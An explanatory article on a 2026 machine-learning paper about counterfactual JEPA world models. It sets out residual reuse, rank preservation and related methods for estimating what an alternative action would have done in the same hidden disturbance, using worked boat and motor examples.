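# Counterfactual JEPA world models: the November 2026 paper by Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku

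## What the paper asks and where it came from

*Counterfactual World Models* is a machine-learning paper that Randall Balestriero, Yann LeCun and Kerda Varaku posted in November 2026. It concerns models that predict the results of actions. After an action has had its result, such models do not normally estimate what a different action would have led to in the same circumstances. The paper presents a simple method for estimating this, with tests in physical simulators.

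Their running example is a boat. The boat picks a heading, an unseen current pushes it, and it ends up away from the predicted spot. The researchers ask where another heading would have taken it in the same current. In the paper's opening figure, the current varies slowly from place to place and over time, and the alternative heading is −126 degrees. The figure can include the true answer because the boat is simulated, so the researchers can rerun the event with a new heading and the same current, which they couldn't do with a real boat.

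Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku write that the answer separates bad decisions from bad luck. If the boat misses its mooring, one can compare the chosen heading with the alternatives over all the currents the boat might have met, or only in the current it did meet. If the heading was the best bet beforehand but another would have done better in the actual current, the result was bad luck. If the heading was a poor bet and also did worse than the alternatives in the actual current, the miss can't be blamed on the current. Telling bad decisions from bad luck requires both comparisons, and an ordinary model of the boat can supply only the first.

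The current is an example of a *hidden disturbance*, which is anything unobserved that affects one step of the motion. Other examples are a gust of wind on a drone, an unknown load on a robot arm and a miscalibrated motor. In each case, an engineer who knew the answer could debug a failure or find in hindsight the command that would have reached the goal.

### World models and JEPA

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Quanta Magazine compares it to a computational snow globe, a small copy of reality in which an AI system can evaluate a decision before making it. LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila consider world models essential.

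For the boat, the state is roughly its position and velocity. A camera doesn't record these directly, only pixels, and a model could in principle learn to predict the next picture pixel by pixel. In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. According to IBM's *Beyond language*, his reason was that the world is too unpredictable for a model to generate every detail of the future. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École Normale Supérieure, gives a more practical reason in Polytechnique Insights, which is that a model will better predict what a moving system does next if it is given an abstract representation of that system.

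A JEPA has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a predictor, which takes those features and an action and forecasts the features of the next image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the forecast and the features that the encoder computes from the real next image. *World model su GPU*, an Agenda Digitale article on an earlier LeCun and Balestriero model, describes a problem with this training, known as collapse. If the encoder trains alongside the predictor, it can learn to map every image to the same features, which makes every forecast correct but leaves the features with no information about the images.

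*Counterfactual World Models* avoids the trap by using *frozen encoders*, networks that other researchers had already trained on images and that Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku leave unchanged. They train only a fairly small predictor on top. The two main encoder families are DINOv2, from Meta, and the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned by reconstructing blanked-out patches of images. Although the encoder learned from pixels, they count the world model as a JEPA however its encoder was trained, because the predictor forecasts only features.

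The question grew out of earlier work on what such models can learn. LeWorldModel, the subject of the Agenda Digitale article, appeared in March 2026. It has 15 million parameters, trains its encoder and predictor together on one graphics processor, and compresses each image into 192 numbers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that in May David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory proved with LeCun and Balestriero that one kind of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its images, such as position and velocity, up to a rotation. The proof assumes, among other strong conditions, that the variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training data cover the possible states evenly. On a simulated two-joint arm, the model recovered the joint angles almost perfectly with even exploration (an R², or share of variance explained, of about 0.95),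 but R² never passed 0.5 when the data came from a controller pursuing a goal. In October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presented a JEPA that learns to propose actions as well as predict their results, and that plans 32 times faster than its predecessors.

None of these gains would be enough to determine the current. A model could recover the boat's position and speed exactly, as the May theorem guarantees under its conditions, and still contain no information about the current during a particular event.

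### Why the prediction is an average

Training a predictor usually means penalising its squared error. This determines what the predictor returns when the same starting state and action can lead to different outcomes.

Take one starting point and one heading, and suppose the current carries the boat two metres to the left half the time and two metres to the right the other half. A model that always predicts "left" has a squared error of 0 in half the events and of 16 in the rest, which averages 8. A model that predicts the midpoint has a squared error of 4 every time. So training favours the midpoint, where the boat never lands. In general, if Y is the outcome and c the prediction,

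E[(c − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (c − E[Y])²,

where E is the average over disturbances and Var the variance. The prediction has no influence on the variance. The other term vanishes only when c equals the average outcome. More data or a larger network brings the prediction closer to that average and never past it, and the paper proves the same for image features under any fixed encoder.

Before the boat sets off, nobody can know which current it will meet, so the average over all currents is the best available forecast under squared error. Once the boat has landed two metres to the left, the landing point is good evidence about the current. But an ordinary world model queried about a different heading doesn't use this evidence and returns the average over all currents again.

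### Prediction, intervention and the single event

The paper describes the boat, and every other system it treats, with one equation, in which the next state is a fixed function F of the current state s, the action a and the disturbance ε. People often confuse three questions that can be asked with this equation.

*Prediction* means estimating what will probably happen, given the present state and whoever or whatever is choosing the actions. *Intervention* means estimating what would happen on average if someone imposed a particular action. The two estimates can differ. Suppose a skipper feels the current and steers against it. Each heading in the logs then goes with the kind of current that prompted it, so what followed a hard left turn is a poor guide to what a hard left turn would do whatever the current. Researchers in causal inference mark the difference by writing do(a) for an action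 that someone sets from outside.

The *individual counterfactual*, F(s, a′, ε), is what would have happened in this event if the action had been a′ instead of a, with the same start s and the same disturbance ε that really occurred. An intervention averages over the currents the boat might meet, whereas here the current is already fixed but unknown, and the observed landing spot is evidence about it.

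*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) says that developers of world models have used the word "counterfactual" loosely. Its example is Vista, a model that generates driving video, whose developers claimed it could reason counterfactually. Such a model takes the shared past and an alternative trajectory and generates a future to match. It doesn't use what the other cars actually did next, so its output is a plausible future under that action, which answers the question about intervention. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same criticism more sharply, arguing that unless the background circumstances stay as they were in the real event, the result is "only conditional generation with causal language attached."

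### Average and individual effects

The same distinction applies to the *effect* of an action, the difference between its outcome and that of some other action. The paper's definitions of effects come from the study of medical and social programmes, where the action is a treatment. Y(a) denotes the outcome that would result from action a.

- The average treatment effect is E[Y(a′) − Y(a)], the mean difference over the whole population of events.
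- The conditional average treatment effect is E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | Z = z], the mean difference over events that share the same information z beforehand, for instance the same view from the boat's camera.
- The individual treatment effect is Yᵢ(a′) − Yᵢ(a), the difference in one event i, under the one disturbance that occurred in it.

A trained world model gives the conditional average effect with little extra work, by subtracting its prediction for one heading from its prediction for the other. This works if the logs cover both headings and the logged actions depended on nothing hidden from the model, which excludes the skipper example above. The individual effect is harder to get because each logged event has only one heading and one landing spot, so the logs don't contain the landing spot for the other heading.

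How much this matters depends on the disturbance. A uniform current moves the boat by the same amount whatever its heading, so turning the boat shifts its landing spot equally in every event, and the individual effect equals the conditional average. But a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command. If doubling the command carries a vehicle two metres further with a healthy motor and one metre further with a motor at half strength, and the two are equally common, the average effect is one and a half metres, which is wrong for every vehicle. The paper uses the term "interaction" when the effect of switching from one action to another depends on the disturbance.

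### What the paper claims

The paper's central negative claim is that no world model can learn individual counterfactuals from ordinary records alone, however large the model or the set of records. Two worlds can match in everything such records contain and still differ on where the boat would have gone. *World Models* (2026), a survey from June, had already listed this among the field's basic limits, and Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku cite older versions from statistics and causal inference. They add proofs framed for world models, including generative models that reproduce the full spread of outcomes perfectly, and then look to physics for the missing information.

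Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku claim that for many physical systems a very simple correction is nearly enough: adding the gap between the observed and predicted outcomes to the prediction for the other action. If the boat turned left and landed two metres downstream of the forecast, the correction moves the forecast for a right turn two metres downstream too. It needs no further training and no examples of the same event under two actions. It is a good approximation when the action and the disturbance push on the system as separate forces and the step is short. The researchers prove that under these conditions, the share of the disturbance's effect that the correction gets wrong shrinks with the square of the step's duration. No other method with the same information can guarantee a faster rate in the worst case.

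Control engineers have long reused errors to correct machines, and causal inference has an equivalent for systems in which noise adds to the outcome. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku acknowledge both, but they consider it an open question whether the practice has any justification for models learned from images. They report large gains in simulation over the same models without the correction. They also name cases where the correction fails, including collisions and faults that scale a command.

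### Publication, title and reception

According to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), the paper appeared on arXiv, the open repository for research papers, on November 18, 2026. A version titled "Counterfactual World Models: Natura Non Facit Saltus" was already in the news by November 9. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, an aggregator's summary, calls it a preprint but does not say where it appeared. The Romanian site Playtech covered the same version in *O metodă inspirată de o idee veche de 300 de ani* and credits the story to The Register, a British technology site. Playtech lists Balestriero at Brown University and AMI Labs, and LeCun at New York University and AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta. Neither Head Topics nor Playtech gives an affiliation for Varaku.

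The clearest change between the versions is the subtitle, which on arXiv became "JEPAs That Reason About 'What If'". Head Topics and Playtech quote the same results for choosing actions as the arXiv text, but mention only the DINOv2 and MAE encoders. The arXiv paper tests four more, so either the authors extended the experiments between versions or the reporters left the extra encoders out. The arXiv text still calls *natura non facit saltus* "the principle behind our title", which refers to the old title.

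The Latin phrase means "nature makes no leaps", and Playtech attributes the principle to Gottfried Leibniz, a philosopher of some three centuries ago. In the paper it stands for gradual change. Over a short moment, the engine and the current each move the boat a little. Each affects the other only through the small displacement it has already caused, so the total movement is very nearly the sum of the two. Playtech notes that quantum mechanics has put the principle in doubt, but this hardly matters for boats. A more serious difficulty is that gradual change is not enough for the correction to work. The worn motor also acts gradually, but the correction fails for it because the fault scales the engine's push instead of adding a push of its own. The paper states explicitly that the correction also assumes separate forces, which the principle does not guarantee.

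Some of the coverage missed this point. Head Topics lists "a weak motor", along with an unexpected load and a current, as surprises after which a robot could work out a better second attempt. That is a fair summary if the motor is off by a fixed amount, but the paper's analysis predicts failure if the motor delivers only part of each command.

The name has caused some confusion because *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, by Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, had already used nearly the same one for a different method. That method masks parts of a video and prompts a predictor with altered inputs to extract visual structure. A footnote in *Counterfactual World Models* distinguishes the two uses.

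By early December 2026, the paper had received press coverage, but no substantial response from other researchers had surfaced. The Infobae piece, an opinion article of November 28, calls the work a significant advance but adds that it does not solve the problem of causality in AI generally.

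## Approaches that model the disturbance or learn from paired outcomes

Because the logs never record where the boat would have landed under another heading, a method must specify which outcome under the new heading corresponds to the one that occurred. Statisticians call this correspondence a *coupling*. Researchers have obtained couplings from known equations, shared random numbers, an assumption about ranks, and data in which the same event happens twice. Some other methods described as "counterfactual" provide no coupling because they address a different problem.

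### Inferring the disturbance

The standard recipe comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal inference. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its direct causes and some unobserved background factors. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, summarise Pearl's procedure in three steps:

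1. *Abduction*: use the observed event to work out the background factors.
2. *Action*: delete the equation that normally determines the action, and fix the action at its alternative value.
3. *Prediction*: run the equations again with the same background factors.

Suppose the vehicle with the worn motor travels a distance equal to the command multiplied by the motor's efficiency. If the command was 10 metres and the vehicle travelled 6, abduction gives an efficiency of 0.6, so a command of 20 metres would have taken it 12 metres. If there may also have been a headwind, one observation isn't enough to determine the efficiency. It could have been 0.6 in still air, or 0.8 with a headwind that shortened the distance by 2 metres, in which case the larger command would have taken the vehicle 14 metres. Abduction then gives several possible backgrounds, each with a probability, so the prediction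 is also a spread of outcomes.

The procedure works for any kind of disturbance, including faults that scale a command, as long as the equations are right. But Wu and colleagues point out that the true equations are usually unknown and estimating them requires assumptions, such as linearity or noise that adds to the outcome. The survey *World Models* notes that the same limit applies to learned world models.

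*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* applies the three steps to video. A car's camera has recorded a short drive in which another car pulled out of a side street, and the model must predict what the camera would have recorded if its own car had accelerated. This requires the distribution p(w | H, F⁺), where w is the state of the world, H is the frames before the change of action, and F⁺ is the recorded frames after it. An ordinary driving model ignores F⁺, where the other car appears, and in effect averages over p(w | H), the worlds compatible with the earlier frames.

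The researchers' remedy needs no training. In the abduction step, a depth-estimation network turns the later frames into coloured 3D points. The method then moves the camera to where the alternative action would have put it and projects the points into the new view. A pretrained driving model fills in what the original camera did not record, such as the road behind a bus.

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay a scene with a different action. Each of the 186 cases covers one second of video after the change. A score of 0 means the prediction resembles a run in which the other vehicle never made its manoeuvre, and 1 means it matches the true replay. Adding the recorded evidence raised the scores of two driving models, Vista from 0.38 to 0.70 and DrivingWorld from 0.31 to 0.67. When the researchers substituted evidence from half a second earlier, the scores fell to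 about 0.4, so the gain depends on having evidence from the right moment of the right event.

However, the test makes the coupling easy, because the other vehicles follow fixed scripts whatever the camera's car does. The action therefore changes little except the viewpoint. Pasting the projected points over the ordinary prediction already gave 0.68 and 0.67, so geometry accounts for nearly all the recovered signal. The researchers restrict the method to roughly the first second, because other drivers would react after that. The method would not help with the boat even over one second. The current and the heading move the same hull, so the picture contains no separate object to carry over into the new view.

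### Sharing random noise between two videos

Abduction is difficult because the disturbance is unobserved. When a model has generated a video itself, though, the computer can simply store every random number that went into it. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, build their method on this fact. They consider interactive video models, which produce a video step by step:

next frames = G(frames so far, action, noise).

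The method returns to a chosen step of a finished video, keeps everything before it, changes the actions from there on and reuses the stored noise at each later step. The new video then differs from the original only because of the actions. *D'ARTAGNAN* (2022) earlier generated counterfactual videos with a related technique, a twin network, in which a factual and a hypothetical copy of a causal model share their noise. Ma and colleagues apply the idea to models that respond to a stream of actions.

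Their strongest argument is that abduction becomes exact, since there is nothing to infer. Shared noise also allows a check on each pair of videos. If the boat turns left instead of right, a lighthouse on the shore should look the same in both. Any difference is then the model's error, whereas with fresh noise it might be due to chance. A simulator can mark the parts of the picture that the action could have affected. Ma and colleagues propose rewarding a model in training for matching the simulator inside that region and leaving everything outside it unchanged. So far they have illustrated the construction only in a small grid world. The check fails when the action moves the camera, because every pixel may then legitimately change.

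The exactness applies only to videos the model generated. For a real boat trip, someone would first have to find the noise that makes the model reproduce it, and existing techniques do this only approximately. Even finding the right noise would not settle what that noise should produce under another heading. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku prove that training on ordinary records does not determine this.

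The sampling method can change the counterfactual answer. Suppose a model predicts that the boat will land on the left or in the centre with equal probability under heading A, and in the centre or on the right with equal probability under heading B. One method draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the zones from left to right. A boat that landed in the centre under A must have had a number above 0.5, and the same number puts it on the right under B. The Gumbel method instead adds a separate random score to the logarithm of each zone's probability and picks the zone with the highest total. A boat that landed in the centre under A probably had a high score for the centre, so with the same scores it lands there under B two times out of three.

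Ma and colleagues allow either kind of noise and describe the two as equivalent. Each outcome has the same probability under both, so they are equivalent for generating videos, but they lead to different answers about what would have happened.

### Keeping an event's rank

Sampling from left to right has a property that can serve as an assumption in its own right. Of two boats, the one that lands further right under A never lands further left under B. Wu and colleagues assume such *rank preservation* in order to do without Pearl's equations. Among individuals with the same known characteristics z, whoever has the higher outcome under one treatment would also have the higher outcome under the other. If y is the observed outcome under action a, the counterfactual outcome y′ under a′ then satisfies

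P(Y(a′) ≤ y′ | z) = P(Y(a) ≤ y | z).

In words, one finds the observed outcome's quantile under the actual action and takes the outcome at the same quantile under the alternative. Suppose that worn motors come in five equally common conditions:

| Hidden efficiency | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after a command of 10 m | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Position after a command of 20 m | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
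| Position after a command of −10 m (reverse) | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 | −9 |

The logs contain the positions in each row, but not the efficiencies or how the columns line up. A vehicle that travelled 6 metres on the first command has the second-lowest of five outcomes, so its quantile is 0.4. The second-lowest outcome for the 20-metre command is 12 metres, which is correct. *Counterfactual World Models* proposes adding the prediction error instead. The vehicle fell 1 metre short of the average of 7, and the average for the larger command is 14, so this method gives 13 metres. Rank preservation can therefore handle a fault that scales the command.

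Ranking gives the wrong answer when the vehicle reverses. It predicts −8, the second-lowest position in the last row, but this vehicle would have ended at −6. A strong motor gives a higher position going forwards and a lower one going backwards, so the ranks flip. The mistake can't be detected from the logs, because the five positions are the same whichever vehicle each belongs to. Ranking also requires a single number per outcome. The boat lands at a point on a surface, and an image encoder returns hundreds of numbers. Neither kind of outcome has an obvious order from lowest to highest.

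Earlier methods assumed that the hidden factor takes the same value under both treatments and that the outcome moves strictly in one direction with it. Wu and colleagues prove that rank preservation is weaker, though by their own account only slightly. Their other contribution is a way to find y′ without estimating a quantile for each individual. They choose the number t that minimises

E[|Y(a′) − t| | z] + t · E[sign(Y(a) − y) | z].

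The first term alone is smallest when t is the median of the alternative outcomes. The second term moves the minimum up or down according to the observed outcome's rank. For continuous outcomes, the slope of the whole expression with respect to t is 2P(Y(a′) ≤ t | z) − 2P(Y(a) ≤ y | z), which is zero exactly when t and y are at the same quantile of their respective distributions. Each term involves only one treatment, so the expression can be estimated from ordinary records under the same conditions as average effects.

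On their main simulated datasets, Wu and colleagues had lower errors for individual effects than all twelve rival methods. The simulation suited their method because the treatment multiplied each individual's noise by a constant, which preserves the ranks, and because most of the rivals estimate average effects without using the individual's outcome. The advantage was much smaller on IHDP, a partly simulated dataset built from an infant health programme with 747 participants. Their error there was 1.41 on the data used for fitting, against 1.43 for the next best method, and 1.50 on new data, where one rival had 1.48. They also report better treatment choices on records from a job-training programme, but those records contain only one outcome per person, so they can't be used to test the individual counterfactuals.

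### Learning from paired outcomes

If the data contain the same event under two conditions, a network can learn the coupling without any assumption about ranks or noise. *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) provides such data from about 300,000 simulated experiments with falling block towers, bouncing balls and collisions. Each experiment has two six-second videos. The second starts with one object moved or removed, but the hidden masses and friction stay the same, as does the direction of gravity in the block towers. These hidden properties correspond to the boat's current. The question is still about the same event, but the starting position changes instead of the action.

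The model receives the first video and the altered starting frame, and predicts where the objects will go. It locates the objects, uses a graph network to represent how they affect one another, and compresses the first video into a short code for each object. A second network uses these codes to predict the alternative motion. The training data includes the objects' positions in both videos but not their masses or friction. Since the second video is hard to predict without those properties, the model learns to infer them from the first video and encode them, which is in effect abduction. A simple classifier given only a block's code could identify its combination of mass and friction about two-thirds of the time, compared with a quarter by chance.

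Baradel and colleagues compared their model with the Interaction Network, which receives only the altered start. Their model reduced the mean squared position error from 4.79 to 1.98 for four bouncing balls and from 0.70 to 0.17 for collisions, but only from 0.318 to 0.294 for towers of three blocks. They also asked 100 people to mark where the blocks of a tower would end up. People were off by an average of 59 pixels without the first video and 55 with it, compared with 28 for the model. Assuming that no block would move gave an error of 33 pixels, so doing better than people on this task is not difficult. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, a 2023 review, describes CoPhy as a more thorough test than multiple-choice benchmarks because it requires the precise final state.

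With paired data, the network can learn how hidden properties affect collisions, where adding the prediction error can fail. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which adapted CoPhy to agents that learn by trial and error, notes that it needs many labelled images. Outside a simulator, collecting the pairs is a larger obstacle. An engineer can run a vehicle twice with the same worn motor, but can't send a boat twice through the same passing gust. CoPhy's hidden properties also stay fixed for a whole video, which gives the model six seconds of evidence about them, whereas the only evidence of the boat's current is the spot where the boat lands.

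A good simulator of the real system could replace the paired data. One would search for the currents that reproduce the observed landing spot, then rerun the simulation with those currents and the other heading. This is Pearl's procedure with the simulator serving as the equations, and it has the same weakness when several currents fit.

### Shaping the model during training

Two other methods change what a world model learns from ordinary data. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun and Balestriero co-wrote, starts with an encoder that divides each frame into objects. Training hides some objects' histories, apart from the earliest frame, and the predictor has to reconstruct them from the rest of the scene. If one ball is hidden and another swerves, the swerve is evidence about where the hidden ball went. The predictor has to learn how objects affect one another,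 because it can't succeed by continuing each object's previous motion.

On CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them, hiding four objects during training raised the model's accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. The best number to hide depends on the encoder. With a different one, hiding two objects raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%. In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a target, the model succeeded in 88.7% of attempts, compared with 76.0% when trained without hidden objects. A model that uses image patches instead of objects succeeded in 91.3%, but took more than eight times as long to plan.

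Hiding an object differs from changing an action, however. The plain-language summary of *Causal-JEPA* compares hiding an object to asking what it would be like "if I could only see the rest of the scene". The recording contains the answer, so training needs no coupling. Nam and colleagues accordingly call the queries "counterfactual-like" and say that the method is not guaranteed to identify true causes. CLEVRER does include questions about what would have happened in a particular video, but a separate network answers them after training on examples with known answers. Those answers provide information about alternative outcomes that the world model's own training does not.

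*AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Consecutive images are usually so similar that a model can achieve a low error by predicting almost no change. Such a model gives nearly the same forecast for every action, so it is useless for choosing between them. AD-WM instead predicts the change in the features. Qiu and colleagues also train auxiliary networks to recover the action from the current features and the predicted next ones, which the networks can't do if the prediction doesn't depend on the action. These networks are discarded after training.

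On difficult starting positions in a simulated cube-moving task, success rose from 3.7% for a matched LeWorldModel to 52.0%. Much of the gain came from predicting changes, which reached 34.7% without the auxiliary networks. LeWorldModel had the lowest prediction error of the five variants and the lowest success rate, although errors in different feature spaces are not strictly comparable. On a real Franka robot arm, 32 of 45 pick-and-place attempts succeeded, compared with 19 of 45 for a different baseline. People supplied images of the intermediate goals, and the trials were not run in random order. *ActSWM* (2026) describes related designs, including Delta-JEPA, which recovers actions from changes in features, and DWM, which separates the effects of actions from changes that would happen anyway.

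In AD-WM, "counterfactual" means comparing possible actions before taking one, which is a question about intervention. AD-WM could still help with the same-event question, because adding the prediction error relies on an accurate difference between the forecasts for two actions. Making the action recoverable should keep that difference from vanishing, but doesn't ensure it's the right size.

### Other methods with the same name

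*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that Venkatesh and colleagues later applied to physical dynamics. A network receives one complete video frame and a few patches of the next, about 1% of it, and fills in the rest, so it has to infer how everything moved from those patches. The researchers can then alter the patches to show part of the scene moving when it didn't, and whatever moves with that part in the prediction probably belongs to the same object. Similar alterations give estimates of motion and depth. The method does not represent hidden disturbances.

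*Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) uses the name for another method. The method converts a video into a structured description of the scene, has a language model edit the description to make a requested change, and generates a new video from the result. It starts from a particular observed scene, but it relies on the language model's general knowledge to determine what follows from the change. It has no step for inferring a disturbance, such as the current that moved the boat, from where the boat landed.

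## Reusing the prediction error

Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku use about the simplest coupling there is, a shift by the prediction error. With μ(a) for the model's prediction under action a, from the actual starting point, the rule is

estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a).

Let positions be in metres east and north. The model predicted (10, 0) for the heading the boat took, but the boat landed at (10, 2). For the other heading the model predicts (6, −3). The estimate is then

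(10, 2) + (6, −3) − (10, 0) = (6, −1).

There are two ways to read this sum. One is to subtract the prediction for the action taken from the observed outcome, which gives the *residual*, (0, 2), and add that to the prediction for turning, (6, −3). This reading explains the name *residual reuse*. The other is to subtract the prediction for the action taken from the prediction for turning, which gives the *action contrast*, (−4, −3), and add that to the landing spot. This reading makes it clearer that the model only has to supply the effect of turning, because the landing spot already reflects this particular current.

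The rule requires two evaluations of an existing model. It also passes a basic test that the unaided model fails, returning the boat's actual landing point when given the heading the boat took. The two predictions cancel for that heading, so the rule returns (10, 2), the correct point, while the unaided model returns (10, 0).

### Correcting features or physical quantities

A JEPA predicts lists of features rather than positions (384 or 768 numbers per image for the paper's main encoders), so the arithmetic can be done in two places.

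One version adds and subtracts the features themselves, which gives another list of features. It needs only the frozen encoder and the predictor, and no labels. The other version first passes the observed features and both predictions through a *readout*, a small network that turns features into angles or positions, and then does the arithmetic on those. Training the readout requires ordinary frames with known angles or positions. A simulator provides these values directly, but on a real robot they would have to come from sensors.

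The two versions would always agree if the readout were linear, but it is a neural network, so they sometimes differ. Suppose an encoder reduced each image to one number, the square of the boat's distance from the shore, and the readout took the square root. The current moves the boat 1 metre towards the shore or 1 metre away, with equal probability. Under the first heading the boat ends up 1 or 3 metres out, and under the second 3 or 5. A well-trained predictor returns the average features, which are (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and (9 + 25)/2 = 17.

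The boat takes the first heading and ends up 3 metres out, so the current pushed it away from the shore and the second heading would have put it 5 metres out. The estimates are:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | √17 | 4.12 |
| Correction in feature space | √(9 + 17 − 5) | 4.58 |
| Correction after the readout | 3 + √17 − √5 | 4.89 |

Correcting after the readout does better because the current adds to the distance, not to its square. It still isn't exact, since the square root of an average feature differs from the average distance. If the effects instead add in the features and the readout is nonlinear, correcting the features is exact and correcting after the readout isn't. The better choice therefore depends on where the effects come closest to adding. In the paper's main tests, correcting after the readout was more accurate in every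 environment.

### When the rule is exact

Suppose the action and the disturbance contribute separate terms to the outcome:

outcome = m(a) + q(ε),

where m(a) is the contribution of the action and q(ε) that of the disturbance ε. Both may depend on the starting point, which is the same for the two actions. If q̄ is the average of q(ε) over all disturbances, the rule works out as follows:

- The prediction for the action taken is m(a) + q̄.
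- The residual is m(a) + q(ε) − m(a) − q̄ = q(ε) − q̄.
- Adding this to the prediction for the other action gives m(a′) + q̄ + q(ε) − q̄ = m(a′) + q(ε), which is the true answer.

The disturbance can be large and have a nonzero average. If the current usually runs north, the predictions include that drift, and the residual contains only the departure from it.

When the command and the disturbance are separate terms added together, residual reuse can also skip Pearl's abduction step, because there is no need to work out what the disturbance was. A drift of two metres might come from a moderate current, or from a strong one that a headwind partly offset, but both explanations imply the same landing spot for the other heading. The choice between the worn motor and the headwind did matter, because wear scales the command instead of adding to it.

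The separate terms are sufficient for the rule to be exact, but not necessary. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku show that the estimate minus the true answer always equals the average effect of switching actions minus the effect in this event. The rule is therefore exact for a given pair of actions if and only if switching between them changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, the error depends on how much that amount varies.

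### Why no other rule will do

The researchers also prove that, among rules that use the distribution of outcomes under each action and one observed event, residual reuse is the only one that is right in every world with separate terms. In such a world, the true answer is the observed outcome plus m(a′) − m(a). This equals the observed outcome plus μ(a′) − μ(a), because the average disturbance q̄ cancels from the difference between the two predictions. Residual reuse gives this same answer, so any rule that is always right must agree with it.

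This result is weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't settle what a rule should do in worlds without separate terms. The rank-preservation rule of Wu and colleagues is also exact when a single-number outcome has separate terms, since shifting every outcome by the same distance keeps their order. The two rules disagree about the worn motors' larger command, where only rank preservation is right. The terms cannot be separate in that case, because the logged positions spread over 4 metres under one command (5 to 9) and 8 metres under the other (10 to 18).

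The result matters most when the logs fit a model with separate, additive terms but the true process is different. When the same five motors run in reverse, their positions as a set are the forward positions shifted by 14 metres, exactly as additive terms would produce. Any rule that is right in every additive world must then make the same mistake as ranking, and answer −8 instead of −6 for the vehicle that went 6 metres forwards. Choosing a rule therefore requires knowing how the disturbance affects the position.

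### What the predictor has to learn

Residual reuse uses only the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions, so any error they share cancels out. If the model places both landing spots a metre too far north, its predictions become (10, 1) and (6, −2), but the estimate is still (6, −1). If only the second prediction is a metre off, the estimate is also a metre off.

Ordinary training targets the right quantity, because predicting the average outcome minimises squared error under any fixed encoder. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku conclude that how the encoder was trained doesn't matter for this purpose. One can download an encoder that learned by reconstructing images, discard its original predictor and train a new predictor on the encoder's features. It also isn't necessary to give more weight to records of rarely chosen actions, as statisticians often do. Positive weights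 that depend only on the predictor's inputs leave the ideal predictor unchanged, although they can affect how closely a real network approaches it.

The guarantee applies to an ideal predictor, and only for situations and actions in the data. It also doesn't ensure that the features contain enough information. If two boats look identical but respond differently to the rudder, the ideal predictor gives the average of their responses, which is wrong for each boat.

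To see how close real networks come, the researchers trained predictors on three large simulated datasets, two of robots moving through mazes and one of an agent pushing a block. Each had between 985,000 and nearly 2 million training examples. They then trained a second network to predict the first one's errors from the same inputs. If a predictor has learned the true average, its remaining errors are unpredictable and the second network can't reduce them. In all five combinations of dataset and encoder, the second network failed to reduce the error on new episodes. The check could detect errors of about 1% that the researchers had planted. However, the second network removed 19% of the squared error on a later stretch of the block-pushing data, in which the simulator visited a different mix of states. The average that the predictors had learned for familiar conditions didn't carry over to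 these new ones.

### Who chose the logged actions

A predictor can learn the averages in its logs perfectly and still get the action contrast wrong, depending on how the logged actions were chosen.

An autopilot might steer from the same camera images that the world model receives, with some random variation. It can then react to the current only as far as the images reveal it. Among events with the same images, its choice of heading is therefore unrelated to the current, and headings can be compared fairly. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku prove more generally that if the logged action depends only on the model's inputs and independent randomness, then among events with the same inputs, the average outcome recorded for each action equals the average outcome of imposing it.

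The skipper who steers against the current breaks this condition. Suppose the current pushes the boat 4 metres north or 4 metres south, equally often, and a turn moves it 3 metres in the direction of the turn. The skipper always turns against the current, so trips with a southward turn end 1 metre north and trips with a northward turn end 1 metre south. A model trained on these logs learns that turning north instead of south moves the boat 2 metres south, but the true effect is 6 metres north.

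On one trip, the skipper turned south and ended up 1 metre north. With the same current, a northward turn would have taken the boat 7 metres north. Residual reuse gives 1 + (−1) − 1 = −1, or 1 metre south. This error can't be detected from the model's performance, because the model predicts every logged trip exactly and every residual is zero. The effects of turn and current add exactly in this example, so the error comes entirely from the contrast.

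Reweighting the records doesn't fix the problem, because the logs contain no trip on which the skipper turned with the current. Giving the model whatever the skipper was responding to would fix it, as would choosing some of the headings at random. An autopilot can cause the same problem if it has a longer memory than the model. It could work out a persistent current from several past images and steer against it, while a model that receives only the latest image couldn't detect the current.

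The logs must also cover the actions in question. If an autopilot never turns hard, its logs contain no evidence about hard turns. If it always picks the same heading for the same image, it satisfies the condition on hidden information, but the logs contain no other heading for that image to compare. Gaps in coverage are at least visible in the logs, unlike a skipper's private knowledge.

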